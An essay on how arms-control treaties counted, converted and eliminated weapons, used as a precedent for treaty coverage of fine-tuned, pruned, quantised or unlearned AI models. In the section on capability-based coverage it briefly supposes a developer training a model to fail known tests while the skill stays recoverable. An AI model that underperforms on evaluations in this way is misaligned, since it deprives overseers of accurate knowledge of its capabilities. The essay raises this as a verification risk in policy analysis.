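# Arms-control conversion and elimination rules as a precedent for modified AI models

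## What did the treaties count, and what is a modified model?

Arms-control treaties that cap the number of weapons also need rules for when a weapon starts and stops counting towards the cap. Between 1990 and 2010 the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and their allies wrote detailed rules of this kind for missiles, launchers, bombers, tanks and helicopters. A treaty on artificial intelligence would need similar rules because AI models change after their initial training. People retrain them for new tasks, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and sometimes try to remove a dangerous skill.

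The B-52H is an American long-range bomber that can carry nuclear weapons. If mechanics alter one so that it can no longer carry them but can still drop conventional bombs, does it count towards a limit on nuclear bombers? Similarly, if an engineer removes a fifth of an AI model's network and the smaller model still runs, does a treaty that covered the original also cover the smaller one?

Under New START, the last American-Russian nuclear treaty, a B-52H bomber that the United States had converted in the agreed way no longer counted towards the numerical limits, but the United States still had to list it in the treaty's database. "Count" can therefore mean either that an item uses up part of a limit or that its owner has duties concerning it. A *treaty-limited item* is a weapon or vehicle that counts towards a treaty's numerical limits. *Coverage* means being subject to a treaty's duties,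 whether or not the item also counts towards a limit. Coverage is probably the more useful notion for AI models. Anybody who holds a model's file can copy it, so a treaty might well set no limit on the number of models.

### Four treaties

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved before the treaty entered into force in December 1994, and Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took on the Soviet obligations. The treaty expired on 5 December 2009. It covered "strategic" arms, roughly those of intercontinental range: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos or on mobile launchers, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and heavy bombers. It limited each side to 1,600 launchers and 6,000 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026). The warhead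 total was calculated under the treaty's counting rules and could differ from the number actually on the missiles.

Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993, but it never entered into force. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Russia declared itself no longer bound in June 2002, a day after the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences. START II would have required that a launcher converted for a new type of ICBM be incapable of launching the old type. For most launchers, the parties would have followed START I's procedures.

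Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, as its long formal title begins, gave each side seven years to get down to these ceilings:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, deployed SLBMs and deployed heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads counted for those missiles and bombers;
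- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

A missile counts as deployed when it sits in an operational launcher. A nuclear-equipped bomber counts as deployed unless it is a test aircraft or is at a repair or production facility. Both sides met the treaty's limits by 5 February 2018 and in 2021 extended it for the five years its text allowed (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). On-site inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and they never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty's expiration on 5 February 2026 left the two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century (Isachenkov, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, 2026). Donald Trump has said that he wants a new pact that includes China,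 which China refuses. The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen that November and announced no plans for arms-control talks.

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, or CFE Treaty, limited non-nuclear forces between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Twenty-two states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, sixteen from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Each group could hold 20,000 battle tanks (no more than 16,500 of them in active units), 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Lower limits applied in smaller zones within the area. Simonet (2025) writes in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* that twenty years of implementation led to the elimination of more than 72,000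 pieces of equipment and more than 5,500 on-site inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO parties then suspended the treaty's operation.

None of the four treaties is in operation at the end of 2026. The precedent consists of their texts and what governments did under three of them.

### Why a ceiling needs rules of entry and exit

A ceiling of 700 means little until both sides agree on what adds to or subtracts from the total. The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia, which New START replaced, limited warheads but contained no common counting rules. Each side used its own method to decide which of its warheads were deployed, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the State Department prepared for the US Senate. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia did not count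 stored bomber weapons. Both governments could therefore report compliance in good faith while counting different things.

Article III of New START specifies, for each kind of item, the event that first made a newly built one subject to the treaty.

| Item | Event that brought it under New START |
|---|---|
| ICBM or SLBM | It first left a production facility |
| Mobile ICBM launcher | It first left a production facility |
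| Silo launcher | Builders first installed and closed the silo door |
| SLBM launcher | The submarine carrying it was first launched |
| Nuclear-equipped heavy bomber | Its airframe first came out of the building where workers had assembled it, or had converted it from an existing bomber |

All of these were physical events at a particular place, and most happened outdoors or at a factory gate, where the other side had some chance of noticing. The owner also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which helped the other side follow it by satellite. A missile still inside the plant did not count, however complete it was.

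Under the second branch of the bomber rule, an airframe could come under the treaty years after it was built if somebody converted it into a nuclear bomber. Similarly, a developer can take a model outside a treaty's scope and train it further until it has the capabilities the treaty is meant to control.

Entry rules also have to define what counts as one item. For missiles stored and transported in separate stages, only the first stage counted as the missile, so that neither side could lower its total by keeping missiles in pieces. Article III names the existing types, including the American Minuteman III, Trident II and B-52H and the Russian RS-24 and Tu-160. The treaty also covered new types that met its definitions. It was weaker on strategic-range weapons that met no definition. Either side could raise such a "new kind" of weapon for discussion, but the *Article-by-Article Analysis* states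 that the side deploying it did not have to wait for the outcome.

The CFE Treaty, by contrast, counted everything in its five categories that was inside the area, unless it fell under one of seven exceptions. These included equipment still in manufacture, equipment used only for research and development, museum pieces, vehicles awaiting export, and vehicles passing through the area for no more than seven days. Exceptions like these invite abuse, so the drafters added a modest check. A state that reported an unusually high number of certain excepted items in more than two successive annual exchanges had to explain why if another state asked.

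The CFE text also separates limits from coverage more explicitly than New START does. It has one definition for equipment "limited by the Treaty" and a longer one for equipment "subject to the Treaty". The longer definition also includes trainer aircraft, unarmed transport helicopters and *look-alikes*. A look-alike has the same chassis as a limited vehicle and looks similar from the outside, but it has been built or altered so that it cannot carry an infantry squad. States had to report their look-alikes to one another, but the treaty set no ceiling on them.

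Under New START, an item counted until its owner converted or eliminated it by the agreed procedures; retiring it from service was not enough. The United States had retired its Minuteman II and Peacekeeper missiles years before 2010, yet both appear in the treaty's list of existing types because some of their silos were still standing. When a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both became "non-deployed", and the owner had to report the change within five days. The empty silo still counted towards the ceiling of 800. Negotiators had added that ceiling to limit "break-out", the rapid return of stored launchers and bombers to the deployed force.

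*Elimination* means destroying or disabling an item in an agreed way, after which it is no longer subject to the treaty. *Conversion* means changing an item in an agreed way, after which it stays in use but no longer counts toward a limit or moves to another category. Under New START's general test for converting launchers and heavy bombers, the item had to become incapable of employing the missiles or nuclear weapons in question, and the other side had to be able to confirm the result. *Re-conversion* means restoring the capability that a conversion removed.

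Negotiators used *attribution rules* for items whose contents were hidden or that were empty on the day of an inspection. An attribution rule assigns a fixed number or status to an item without examining what it carries. New START counted one warhead for every deployed heavy bomber, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. On an ordinary day the bombers carried none, because both countries kept the weapons in storage.

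States did much of the checking by *national technical means*, their own satellites and other remote sensors. The New START parties promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or hide treaty items from them, though they could still use the usual covers and shelters at missile bases. States took disputes and technical questions to a *consultative commission*, a standing body of the treaty's parties. This was the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START and the Joint Consultative Group under the CFE Treaty. The New START Protocol, the long technical document attached to the treaty and published by the U.S. Department of Defense, has one Part on conversion or elimination procedures and another on the commission. The commission could agree on changes to the Protocol without a formal treaty amendment, as long as they did not affect substantive rights or obligations, which is useful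 when technology changes faster than states can ratify amendments.

### What a modified model is

An AI model at issue here is a very large collection of numbers called *weights*. A computer converts the input, such as a sentence, into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer. In a language model, the result is a prediction of the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Training sets the weights. They start out random, and the training program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, until the developer stops the process.

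The size of this effort is the *training compute*. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common estimate for language models is six operations per weight for every token of training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would then have taken

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A *modified model* is a model made by changing the weights of an existing one, the *base model*, which can be done in several ways.

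*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller body of material chosen for a purpose, such as legal documents or examples of good answers. It takes much less computation than the original training. Fine-tuning the model above on a billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 1/15,000 of the amount used to train the base model.

*Pruning* removes weights, usually those that seem to matter least. Picture one unit of a network with four weights: 0.9, −0.05, 0.6 and 0.02. The unit multiplies each of its four inputs by the matching weight and adds up the results. With inputs of 1, 2, 1 and 3 it gives

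0.9 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.46.

An engineer now sets the two smallest weights, −0.05 and 0.02, to zero. This removes half the weights, but the same inputs give 1.50, a change of less than 3 per cent. With inputs of 1, 10, 1 and 0, however, the full unit gives 1.0 and the pruned one gives 1.5. Pruning can leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged on some inputs and spoil it on others, and the share of weights removed is a poor guide to how much the output will change on a given input. Engineers also prune whole units or layers, which makes the model smaller and faster as well as sparser.

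*Quantisation* keeps the weights but stores each one less precisely, like rounding 0.6134 to 0.6. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the 70-billion-weight model from about 140 gigabytes to 35, so it fits on much cheaper hardware.

*Unlearning* aims to remove a specific piece of knowledge or skill, such as how to make a dangerous virus more transmissible, while leaving the rest intact. It is often a form of fine-tuning in which the developer penalises good answers on the unwanted subject. Its purpose is closest to that of converting a bomber, since the owner wants to keep using the item without one of its functions. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the skill is gone and how easily someone could restore it.

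In practice, people combine these methods. A company may prune a model, fine-tune it to recover lost performance, quantise it and publish it. Someone else may then fine-tune it again. Each modification produces a different file, and a treaty would need a rule for each one.

### Covering models by compute or by capability

A treaty could define the models it covers by what went into them or by what they can do.

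Training compute is an attractive measure because it is a number the developer can estimate before training starts. A very large training run also needs a great deal of specialised hardware for weeks or months, which gives outsiders something to look for. Like New START's factory gate, a compute threshold brings an item under the rules at a definite moment, without anyone having to judge what the item is good for. However, compute is only loosely linked to capability, and the link changes over time. As training methods improve, developers get the same performance from fewer operations, so a threshold that once covered only the most capable models starts to miss some of them.

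Modified models raise a further difficulty that the weapons treaties did not have in this form, because training compute is a fact about a model's past. Pruning away half of the 70-billion-weight model does not undo any of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations that produced it. If the modified model inherits the base model's total, no amount of pruning or unlearning can take it out of the treaty, and conversion is impossible by definition. If only the operations spent on the modification count, a trivial fine-tuning run takes the model out of the treaty with one fifteen-thousandth of the original compute. A bare threshold in FLOP does not settle which rule applies, so the drafters would have to specify it.

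Tested capability is closer to what governments worry about. Examiners set the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and the treaty covers models that score above some level. Conversion makes sense under such a rule, because a model that has lost the skill would no longer be covered. But examiners can only test a model once some version of it exists, and the result depends on how hard they try. A poorly worded task can miss a skill the model has. A developer who wants a model out of the treaty could also train it to fail the known tests while the underlying skill remains easy to recover.

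A rule could use compute to decide which models it covers and tests to decide which of them to exempt later. New START worked a little like this. A missile came under the treaty when it left the factory, whatever it would later carry. A bomber was exempted from the limits only after its owner had made it incapable of employing nuclear weapons and the other side could confirm the change.

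## How did a treaty count an item it could not look inside?

A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not what is under the missile's nose cone. This limitation mattered by the 1970s because both superpowers had begun to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. Each warhead is carried in its own *re-entry vehicle*, a cone-shaped casing that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere.

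The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a strategic arms treaty, in 1979, but it never entered into force. It used a *type rule*, which treats every item of a type as having a capability if one of them has shown it. Once a state had flight-tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several, even if it carried only one. The other side could watch flight tests from a distance, so it could apply the rule without opening any missiles.

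SALT II's rule required only a yes-or-no answer for each type. START I capped the number of warheads, so its negotiators had to assign a warhead count to each type.

### Multiplying launchers by warheads

Under START I, each side counted the other's silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers instead of its warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side assumed that every working launcher held a working missile, then multiplied by the number of warheads attributed to that type. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the counting rules arose because verification was technically difficult. A data memorandum listed the attributed numbers for existing types. It also recorded the weapons' locations and, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the missiles' technical characteristics.

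The table below gives some of these numbers for September 1990 and January 2009. The 2009 numbers are warhead counts divided by missile counts from the US State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Names beginning with SS are American names for Soviet missiles.

| Missile | Warheads each, 1990 | Warheads each, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US, silo) | 3 | varied: 1,250 for 550 missiles |
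| Peacekeeper (US, silo) | 10 | none deployed |
| Trident I (US, submarine) | 8 | 6 |
| Trident II (US, submarine) | 8 | 8 |
| SS-18 (Soviet, silo) | 10 | 10 |
| SS-19 (Soviet, silo) | 6 | 6 |
| SS-25 (Soviet, road-mobile) | 1 | 1 |
| SS-N-18 (Soviet, submarine) | 3 | 3 |

The treaty counted a missile of a type introduced later as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had used on that type in any one flight test. An owner might have tried to keep that number low by rehearsing the release of re-entry vehicles without letting any go. The treaty text, in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, therefore counts rehearsed releases as well as real ones. A missile that released three vehicles and went through the manoeuvre for two more was counted as tested with five.

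An owner might also have tested a powerful missile with fewer vehicles than it could lift. For most new types the drafters set a floor based on *throw-weight*, roughly the payload that a missile can send towards its targets. The attributed number could not be less than the nearest whole number below

0.40 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type.

A hypothetical missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest tested reentry vehicle of 150 kilograms would count as carrying at least five warheads, even if its owner had never tested it with more than two. The formula divides 40 percent of the throw-weight, or 800 kilograms, by 150 kilograms, which gives 5.33. This minimum did not automatically apply to front sections of a "fundamentally new design". The treaty's consultative commission had to agree on a rule for those, and until it did, the missile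 counted as carrying the largest number of warheads it had been tested with.

The parties also promised not to deploy or test a missile with more re-entry vehicles than its attributed number, and not to raise that number later. They had to broadcast the technical measurements from their flight tests, mostly without encryption, and hand over recordings. Inspectors could also look at individual deployed missiles, but only to confirm that each carried no more re-entry vehicles than its attributed number. This was easier to check than an exact count, and a party that had loaded fewer did not have to reveal how many.

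### Downloading

A fixed number is hard on an owner who has really taken warheads off. START I allowed each side to lower the number attributed to some existing types, which arms controllers call *downloading*. Because the owner could keep the spare warheads for a later break-out, the conditions were strict:

- Each side could take no more than 1,250 warheads off its total in this way at any one time.
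- The American reductions could come from the Minuteman III and two other types, and the Soviet ones from the SS-N-18 and two other types.
- The two other types could contribute no more than 500 warheads between them, and no missile of those types could drop by more than four.
- If the drop was more than two, the owner had to destroy the platform that held the re-entry vehicles and fit a new one. On the Minuteman III, any drop at all required this.
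- ICBMs of one type with different attributed numbers could not share a base. For submarine missiles of one type, the submarines could not use bases on the same ocean.

The last condition let an observer infer from a missile's location which warhead count applied to it. Neither side could download its existing "heavy" ICBMs, so the Soviet Union could not lower its total by declaring that its largest missiles, including the SS-18, now carried fewer warheads.

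A single type of missile could use most of the 1,250-warhead allowance. The Soviet Union had 224 SS-N-18s in 1990, and the treaty counted four warheads for each against the allowance. That used 896 and left 354. On the American side, cutting all 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have used 1,000.

The United States later lowered the Trident I's warhead count from eight to six, the largest reduction it could make without replacing the platforms. Once a state had reduced the count on a submarine missile, known as downloading, it could not give any new type of submarine missile a count higher than the lowest it had claimed. After the Trident I, a new American submarine missile could therefore have had at most six warheads. Without this rule, a state could have received credit for downloading and then put the warheads back on a new missile.

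### Forty bombers, counted several ways

Bombers needed a different number because what they carry changes from one mission to the next. START I attributed ten warheads to each American bomber equipped for nuclear cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres, although the United States could equip such a bomber for up to 20. The Soviet figure was eight, with a maximum of 16. These discounts covered only the first 150 American bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones. Any further bomber counted for as many cruise missiles as its type and variant could carry. In 1990 the United States had 189 B-52s equipped for these missiles, which counted as 1,968 warheads. That total fits ten each for the first 150 and 12 each for the other 39.

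A bomber with only nuclear bombs or shorter-range nuclear missiles counted as one warhead. For 40 B-52H bombers, the results are as follows.

| Way of counting | Warheads |
|---|---|
| START I, long-range cruise missiles, among the first 150 | 40 × 10 = 400 |
| START I, long-range cruise missiles, beyond the first 150, equipped for 20 each | 40 × 20 = 800 |
| START I, only bombs and shorter-range missiles | 40 × 1 = 40 |
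| New START | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| Carrying capacity, 20 cruise missiles each | 40 × 20 = 800 |

START I used a type rule to decide which bombers counted more heavily against its limits. If one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all bombers of that type counted as equipped for them, except those that were not so equipped and that the other side could distinguish from those that were. The US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to the treaty, defines "distinguishable" as different in the totality of functional and external features that satellites can observe or, if those are inconclusive, that inspectors can see.

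In January 2009 the United States declared 94 B-52s with long-range cruise missiles, which counted as 940 warheads, and 47 without, which counted as 47. If the 47 had looked just like the others, they would have counted as 470. The United States therefore had a strong reason to make the difference visible, so the other side did not have to search for it.

### New START and the declared number

START I and New START both define a "warhead" as a unit of account that counts towards a limit. It need not correspond to a physical bomb. The two treaties count these units differently.

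New START dropped attribution for missiles. Instead, each side declared how many re-entry vehicles were actually on its deployed missiles and updated the figures every six months. Two missiles of the same type could carry different numbers, and those numbers could change. A re-entry vehicle with a conventional weapon inside counted the same as a nuclear one, so inspectors did not have to tell them apart. Decoys and ballast on a nuclear-armed missile did not count, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that they were not nuclear.

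Declared warhead numbers need checking in a way that attributed numbers do not. Each side could make ten base visits a year. On each visit, it received a list of the number of warheads on each missile or bomber there, then picked one missile or three bombers to examine. Suppose that one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, and that each of the ten visits examined one missile chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one false entry in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If only one missile in a hundred were wrong, the chance would fall to just under 10 per cent. Such sampling deters cheating large enough to matter militarily, but it is a poor way to catch a few extra warheads. It also works only while visits continue, and they stopped in 2020.

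The negotiators kept attribution for bombers, counting each as one warhead. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* bases this low figure on the view that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike and therefore make a crisis less dangerous. The figure thus reflected which weapons the negotiators wanted to encourage.

### When a changed missile became a new type

All these rules depend on knowing what type an item belongs to. Missiles change over their service lives as engineers replace motors, lengthen stages and fit new guidance systems. Under START I, a changed missile belonged to a *new type* if it differed from every previously declared type in at least one of these respects:

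- the number of stages;
- the type of propellant in any stage;
- launch weight, by 10 per cent or more;
- the length of the missile without its front section, or of its first stage, by 10 per cent or more;
- the diameter of the first stage, by 5 per cent or more;
- throw-weight, by an increase of 21 per cent or more, together with a change of at least 5 per cent in the length of the first stage.

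Each modified missile was compared with the declared types, which prevented a state from reaching a new missile through a series of small steps. Suppose a missile has a declared launch weight of 40 tonnes. If its owner makes it 9 per cent heavier, it weighs 43.6 tonnes and stays within the type. A second 9 per cent increase brings it to 47.5 tonnes, almost 19 per cent above the declared weight, so it is now a new type.

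A smaller change could produce a *variant*, a class the owner declared within a type, whose items the other side could distinguish from the rest. A missile variant did not automatically get its own warhead number, because START I attributed warheads by type. New START also used the term for missiles and bombers. If the functional difference between two variants was internal, the owner had to add an external difference that inspectors could see.

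The distinction between new and existing types mattered much more under START I than under New START. Under START I, a new type got a new attributed number, but an existing type's number could never be raised. Under New START, an owner had to exhibit a new type and demonstrate the features that set it apart, but the treaty counted the warheads on each missile individually, whatever the missile's type.

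### All models or versions

The CFE Treaty classified modified equipment by the type it came from, not by how much it had changed. Negotiators listed existing types of tank, armoured vehicle, artillery, aircraft and helicopter by name, and agreed that all models or versions of a listed type were deemed to be of that type. They set no percentage of alteration beyond which a tank stopped being a version of the original. The definition of combat aircraft similarly includes any model or version that does other military work, such as reconnaissance or electronic warfare. A fighter rebuilt to carry cameras therefore still counted toward the limit of 6,800 combat aircraft.

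Counting by type suited armies that owned tens of thousands of vehicles in dozens of national versions. An inspector who recognised the type did not need to work out what that vehicle could do. The parties could update the lists of types without amending the treaty, so a new type did not require another ratification. They made exceptions for look-alikes and for some trainer aircraft and helicopters, which had separate rules.

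START I partly followed the same reasoning. A bomber built only for maritime operations could stay outside the treaty unless it was a "model or modification" of a bomber that counted, which the treaty defined as having an essentially identical design. The Soviet Union had 37 Bear D naval aircraft, a version of the Tu-95 bomber. The two governments excluded them through a separate exchange of letters, in which the Soviet side gave assurances about the aircraft's equipment and accepted restrictions on where it based them. Exhibitions of the aircraft supported these assurances.

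### Errors both sides could live with

Under START I, attribution counted empty launchers as if they held missiles. The United States had 50 silos that had held no Peacekeeper since 2005 and 50 that had held no Minuteman III since 2008, and all 100 still counted. Even a silo under demolition counted as containing a deployed missile until the prescribed excavation or explosion was complete, according to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis (part 2)*.

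Bombers produced the opposite error, an under-count, because New START counted each one as a single warhead. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, a critique of the treaty, cites this rule as a reason the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. The complaint is partly right. A state at the ceiling of 1,550 could take 40 warheads off its missiles, add 40 bombers with room for 800 cruise missiles, and still count as having 1,550 warheads. However, the added bombers would take up 40 places under the separate ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which limited the under-count.

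The treaties remained workable despite both errors because both governments could calculate the errors in advance and bargain over them. A limit between rivals probably works better with a somewhat inaccurate count that both sides calculate the same way than with an accurate count that only the owner knows.

The counting rules also gave states an incentive to design weapons around the thresholds. Under START I, a bomber counted as ten warheads if its nuclear cruise missiles had a range of 610 kilometres, but as one if their range was 590 kilometres. For 40 bombers, those 20 kilometres changed the total from 40 to 400. The new-type thresholds created a similar incentive. A state that wanted more warheads on a missile could not raise the number for the existing type, but it could make the missile 10 per cent heavier and test it as a new type, provided that earlier downloading did not rule this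 out.

Thresholds cause less trouble when an item that falls outside one limited category falls into another. In the CFE Treaty, a tracked vehicle with a fully rotating 75-millimetre gun is a battle tank if it weighs at least 16.5 tonnes. If its weight were cut to 16 tonnes, it would still be limited as a "heavy armament combat vehicle". Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks but only 1,500 heavy armament combat vehicles.

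### A descendant of a covered model

Suppose a treaty covers an AI model because examiners have shown that it can break into well-defended computer systems, and an engineer then fine-tunes or prunes it. A type rule would cover the modified model without further testing, since a model of its type has already shown the skill. The rule is easy to apply, but it over-counts, because a model that has really lost the skill stays covered until some procedure like warhead downloading removes it from coverage.

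START I's method of deciding what belongs to a type would work badly for AI models. Fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but normally leaves their number and arrangement alone, so by any measure of size the result is the same type as its base model, even if it has gained a dangerous skill. Removing a fifth of the network would exceed a 10 per cent threshold, so the pruned model would count as a new type with no prior record, although it might still do nearly everything its base model could. Length and weight were useful measures for missiles because they constrain what a missile can lift, but a model's size constrains its skills much more loosely.

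A rule based on descent, like the CFE Treaty's, fits AI models better. Any model made by changing a covered model's weights would count as a version of it, however small the change and however many versions came between them. Drafters who preferred a threshold could at least borrow START I's baseline and measure each version against the declared base model, so that many small modifications could not together take a model outside the rules.

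A type rule also works upwards, from a modified model to its base model, and here the analogy with missiles is weakest. The state that owned a missile type conducted its flight tests and could decide not to show a capability. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a stranger can fine-tune it until it shows the skill. A literal type rule would then bring the base model under the treaty, along with every other model made from it, including ones that hospitals or schools had been using for years. Drafters could avoid this by letting coverage pass only from a model to its descendants, but the stranger's success is also evidence about the base model. The skill was nearly there already if a few hundred examples were enough, but the stranger supplied most of it if it took a very large training run. A sensible rule would have to distinguish these cases. START I did not need to because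 no outsider could add a warhead to somebody else's missile.

START I offers a useful precedent for placing the burden of proof on an item's owner. A bomber whose wings and body covered more than 310 square metres, seen from above, counted as a heavy bomber even if its owner had not declared it as one. The owner could rebut this by giving the consultative commission information that satisfied the other side that the aircraft had neither long-range nuclear cruise missiles nor a range above 8,000 kilometres. A treaty on AI could likewise presume that a descendant of a covered model has the base model's skills unless its developer satisfies the other parties that it does not. However, START I defined range precisely, specifying a 7,500-kilogram load and full internal and external tanks, while an AI developer would have no comparable quantity to cite and would have to rely on tests that can miss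 a skill.

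## When did a bomber, launcher or missile stop counting?

Under START I, an empty silo counted the same as a loaded one until its owner carried out a procedure on it that the other side had agreed to accept. Part Three of the New START Protocol listed the accepted procedures. It begins with general rules, then covers missiles, land-based launchers, submarine launchers, bombers, accidental losses and whole facilities, in that order.

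Under the general rules, an eliminated weapon had to be inoperable, but a converted launcher or bomber only had to be unable to employ the relevant missiles or nuclear weapons, and the other side had to be able to confirm this. The owner could then use the converted launcher or bomber for any purpose consistent with the treaty.

New START banned converting ICBM and SLBM launchers to hold missile-defence interceptors, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the United States never intended to deploy interceptors that way. An owner could convert a launcher to take another type of missile, but the launcher still counted. Part Three had no conversion procedure for missiles. A missile stopped counting only when its owner launched it, fired its first stage on a test stand, or destroyed it.

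### Where to cut

For a solid-fuelled missile, New START's elimination procedures dealt only with the first stage, without which the rest of the missile cannot leave the ground. The owner had three options:

- explode the stage, after which nothing more was necessary;
- burn out the propellant, then either make a hole at least one metre across in the empty motor case or cut the case into two roughly equal pieces;
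- wash out the propellant, then crush or flatten the case or cut it into two roughly equal pieces.

A hole was enough after burning but not after washing, presumably because washing leaves the case in better condition for refilling.

The owner could eliminate a bomber with a single cut that removed a wing, removed the tail section or severed the fuselage, as long as the cut was at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint. A factory joins the large parts of an aircraft at prepared fittings, which mechanics can undo and later reconnect. A cut anywhere else goes through the structure itself, which somebody would have to rebuild before the aircraft could fly. The drafters thus chose a cut that would be hard to reverse.

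Negotiators had reason to worry that eliminations could be reversed. Under the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that abolished the superpowers' intermediate-range missiles, Soviet workers cut up launch vehicles for the SS-23 missile and then welded severed parts back on. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination*, an American commentary on START I, traces one of that treaty's rules to this episode. START I required the owner of a road-mobile launcher to destroy the levelling supports and the mechanism that raised and launched the missile, and to shorten the chassis by at least 0.78 metres, so that nobody could reattach the pieces.

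New START left the owner more choice for some items than for others.

| Act under New START | Who chose the method | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminating a solid-fuelled missile | Owner, from the three methods above | Notice only, if exploded; otherwise inspection for 30 days and normally 60 days in view of satellites |
| Eliminating a liquid-fuelled missile | Owner, freely | Notice naming the method |
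| Eliminating a silo launcher | Owner, from two listed methods or one of its own | Inspection for 30 days; in view for 60 days |
| Eliminating a mobile launcher | Treaty; the owner had to complete every listed step | Inspection for 30 days; normally in view for 60 days or until inspected |
| Eliminating a submarine launcher | Treaty | Submarine in view for 60 days |
| Eliminating a bomber | Owner, from three cuts | Pieces in view for 60 days |
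| Converting a submarine launcher so that it could launch no SLBM | Owner, from two listed methods or one of its own | Inspection for 30 days |
| Converting a bomber to a non-nuclear role | Owner, from two listed methods or one of its own | Inspection for 30 days |

The owner could apply the submarine procedure to a single launch tube or to every tube on the boat. For bombers, one listed method was to alter the places where the aircraft carries its weapons. START I had referred to the "external attachment joints" for pylons, the brackets that hold weapons under a wing. New START referred to "external attachments", so mechanics could modify another part of the fitting and leave the joint alone. The looser wording let the owner comply more cheaply but made it less clear what an inspector should look for.

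The owner of an eliminated item could reuse it for a harmless purpose. For example, the chassis of an eliminated mobile launcher could serve as an ordinary heavy vehicle. If the vehicle stayed at a site that handled treaty items, it needed a paint scheme that satellites could distinguish from a deployed launcher's. The owner could also reuse the pieces of a missile's launch canister but could not export them.

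Neither START I nor New START required countries to destroy nuclear warheads. START I required a country to remove the re-entry vehicles from a mobile missile before destroying the missile, but did not restrict what the country then did with them or the weapons inside. A missile could therefore stop counting while its warheads went into storage.

### Thirty days for inspectors, sixty for satellites

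A state converting a heavy bomber had to do the work at a site it had already declared under the treaty. It told the other side that work had begun and which procedure it was using through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which handled treaty messages for both governments. When the work was finished, it sent a second notice, stopped flying the aircraft and moved it to a viewing site. Inspectors then had 30 days to inspect it there.

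If this was the first bomber of its type to be converted, the state also had to hold an exhibition to demonstrate the procedure and point out the features that distinguished a converted aircraft. Inspectors could look for the same features on later aircraft, so neither government had to go through the full demonstration every time. The exhibition established only what a proper conversion looked like, and inspectors had to see a later aircraft to determine whether it had been converted the same way.

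Submarines needed a different arrangement because neither navy wanted foreign inspectors in its shipyards, where they might see sensitive equipment. The treaty listed a submarine at its home base even while it was being converted in a shipyard. Inspectors could not watch the conversion, but they examined the converted tubes at the base after the submarine returned.

New START relied much more on satellites to check eliminations than to check conversions. Satellites can see that a bomber is missing a wing, so the owner had to leave the pieces in the open for 60 days. An eliminated silo had to stay visible during the work and for 60 days afterwards, and the owner could not grade over the site until that period ended or inspectors had finished. Satellites mostly could not check conversions, because the important changes were inside a weapons bay or a launch tube. A state had to send inspectors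 to confirm those changes, and inspections stopped in 2020.

Once an owner had removed or eliminated everything that brought a base under the treaty, the base moved to a list of formerly declared facilities. Inspectors could still visit it under their quota of eight such inspections a year, which made it riskier to bring weapons back in secret.

### Procedures the owner devised

Paragraph 4 of the general rules let an owner invent a procedure for eliminating a silo or for converting a submarine launcher or bomber. The owner had to describe it in a notice, which could arrive up to five days after work began. If the other side had a question, the two governments discussed it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The owner could be asked to demonstrate the procedure with drawings and photographs, or on site if both agreed. The commission then recorded the procedure, and the owner could use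 it on other items of the same type.

According to the American reading in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a party had to discuss and demonstrate a new procedure on request but "would not be obligated to delay" using it.

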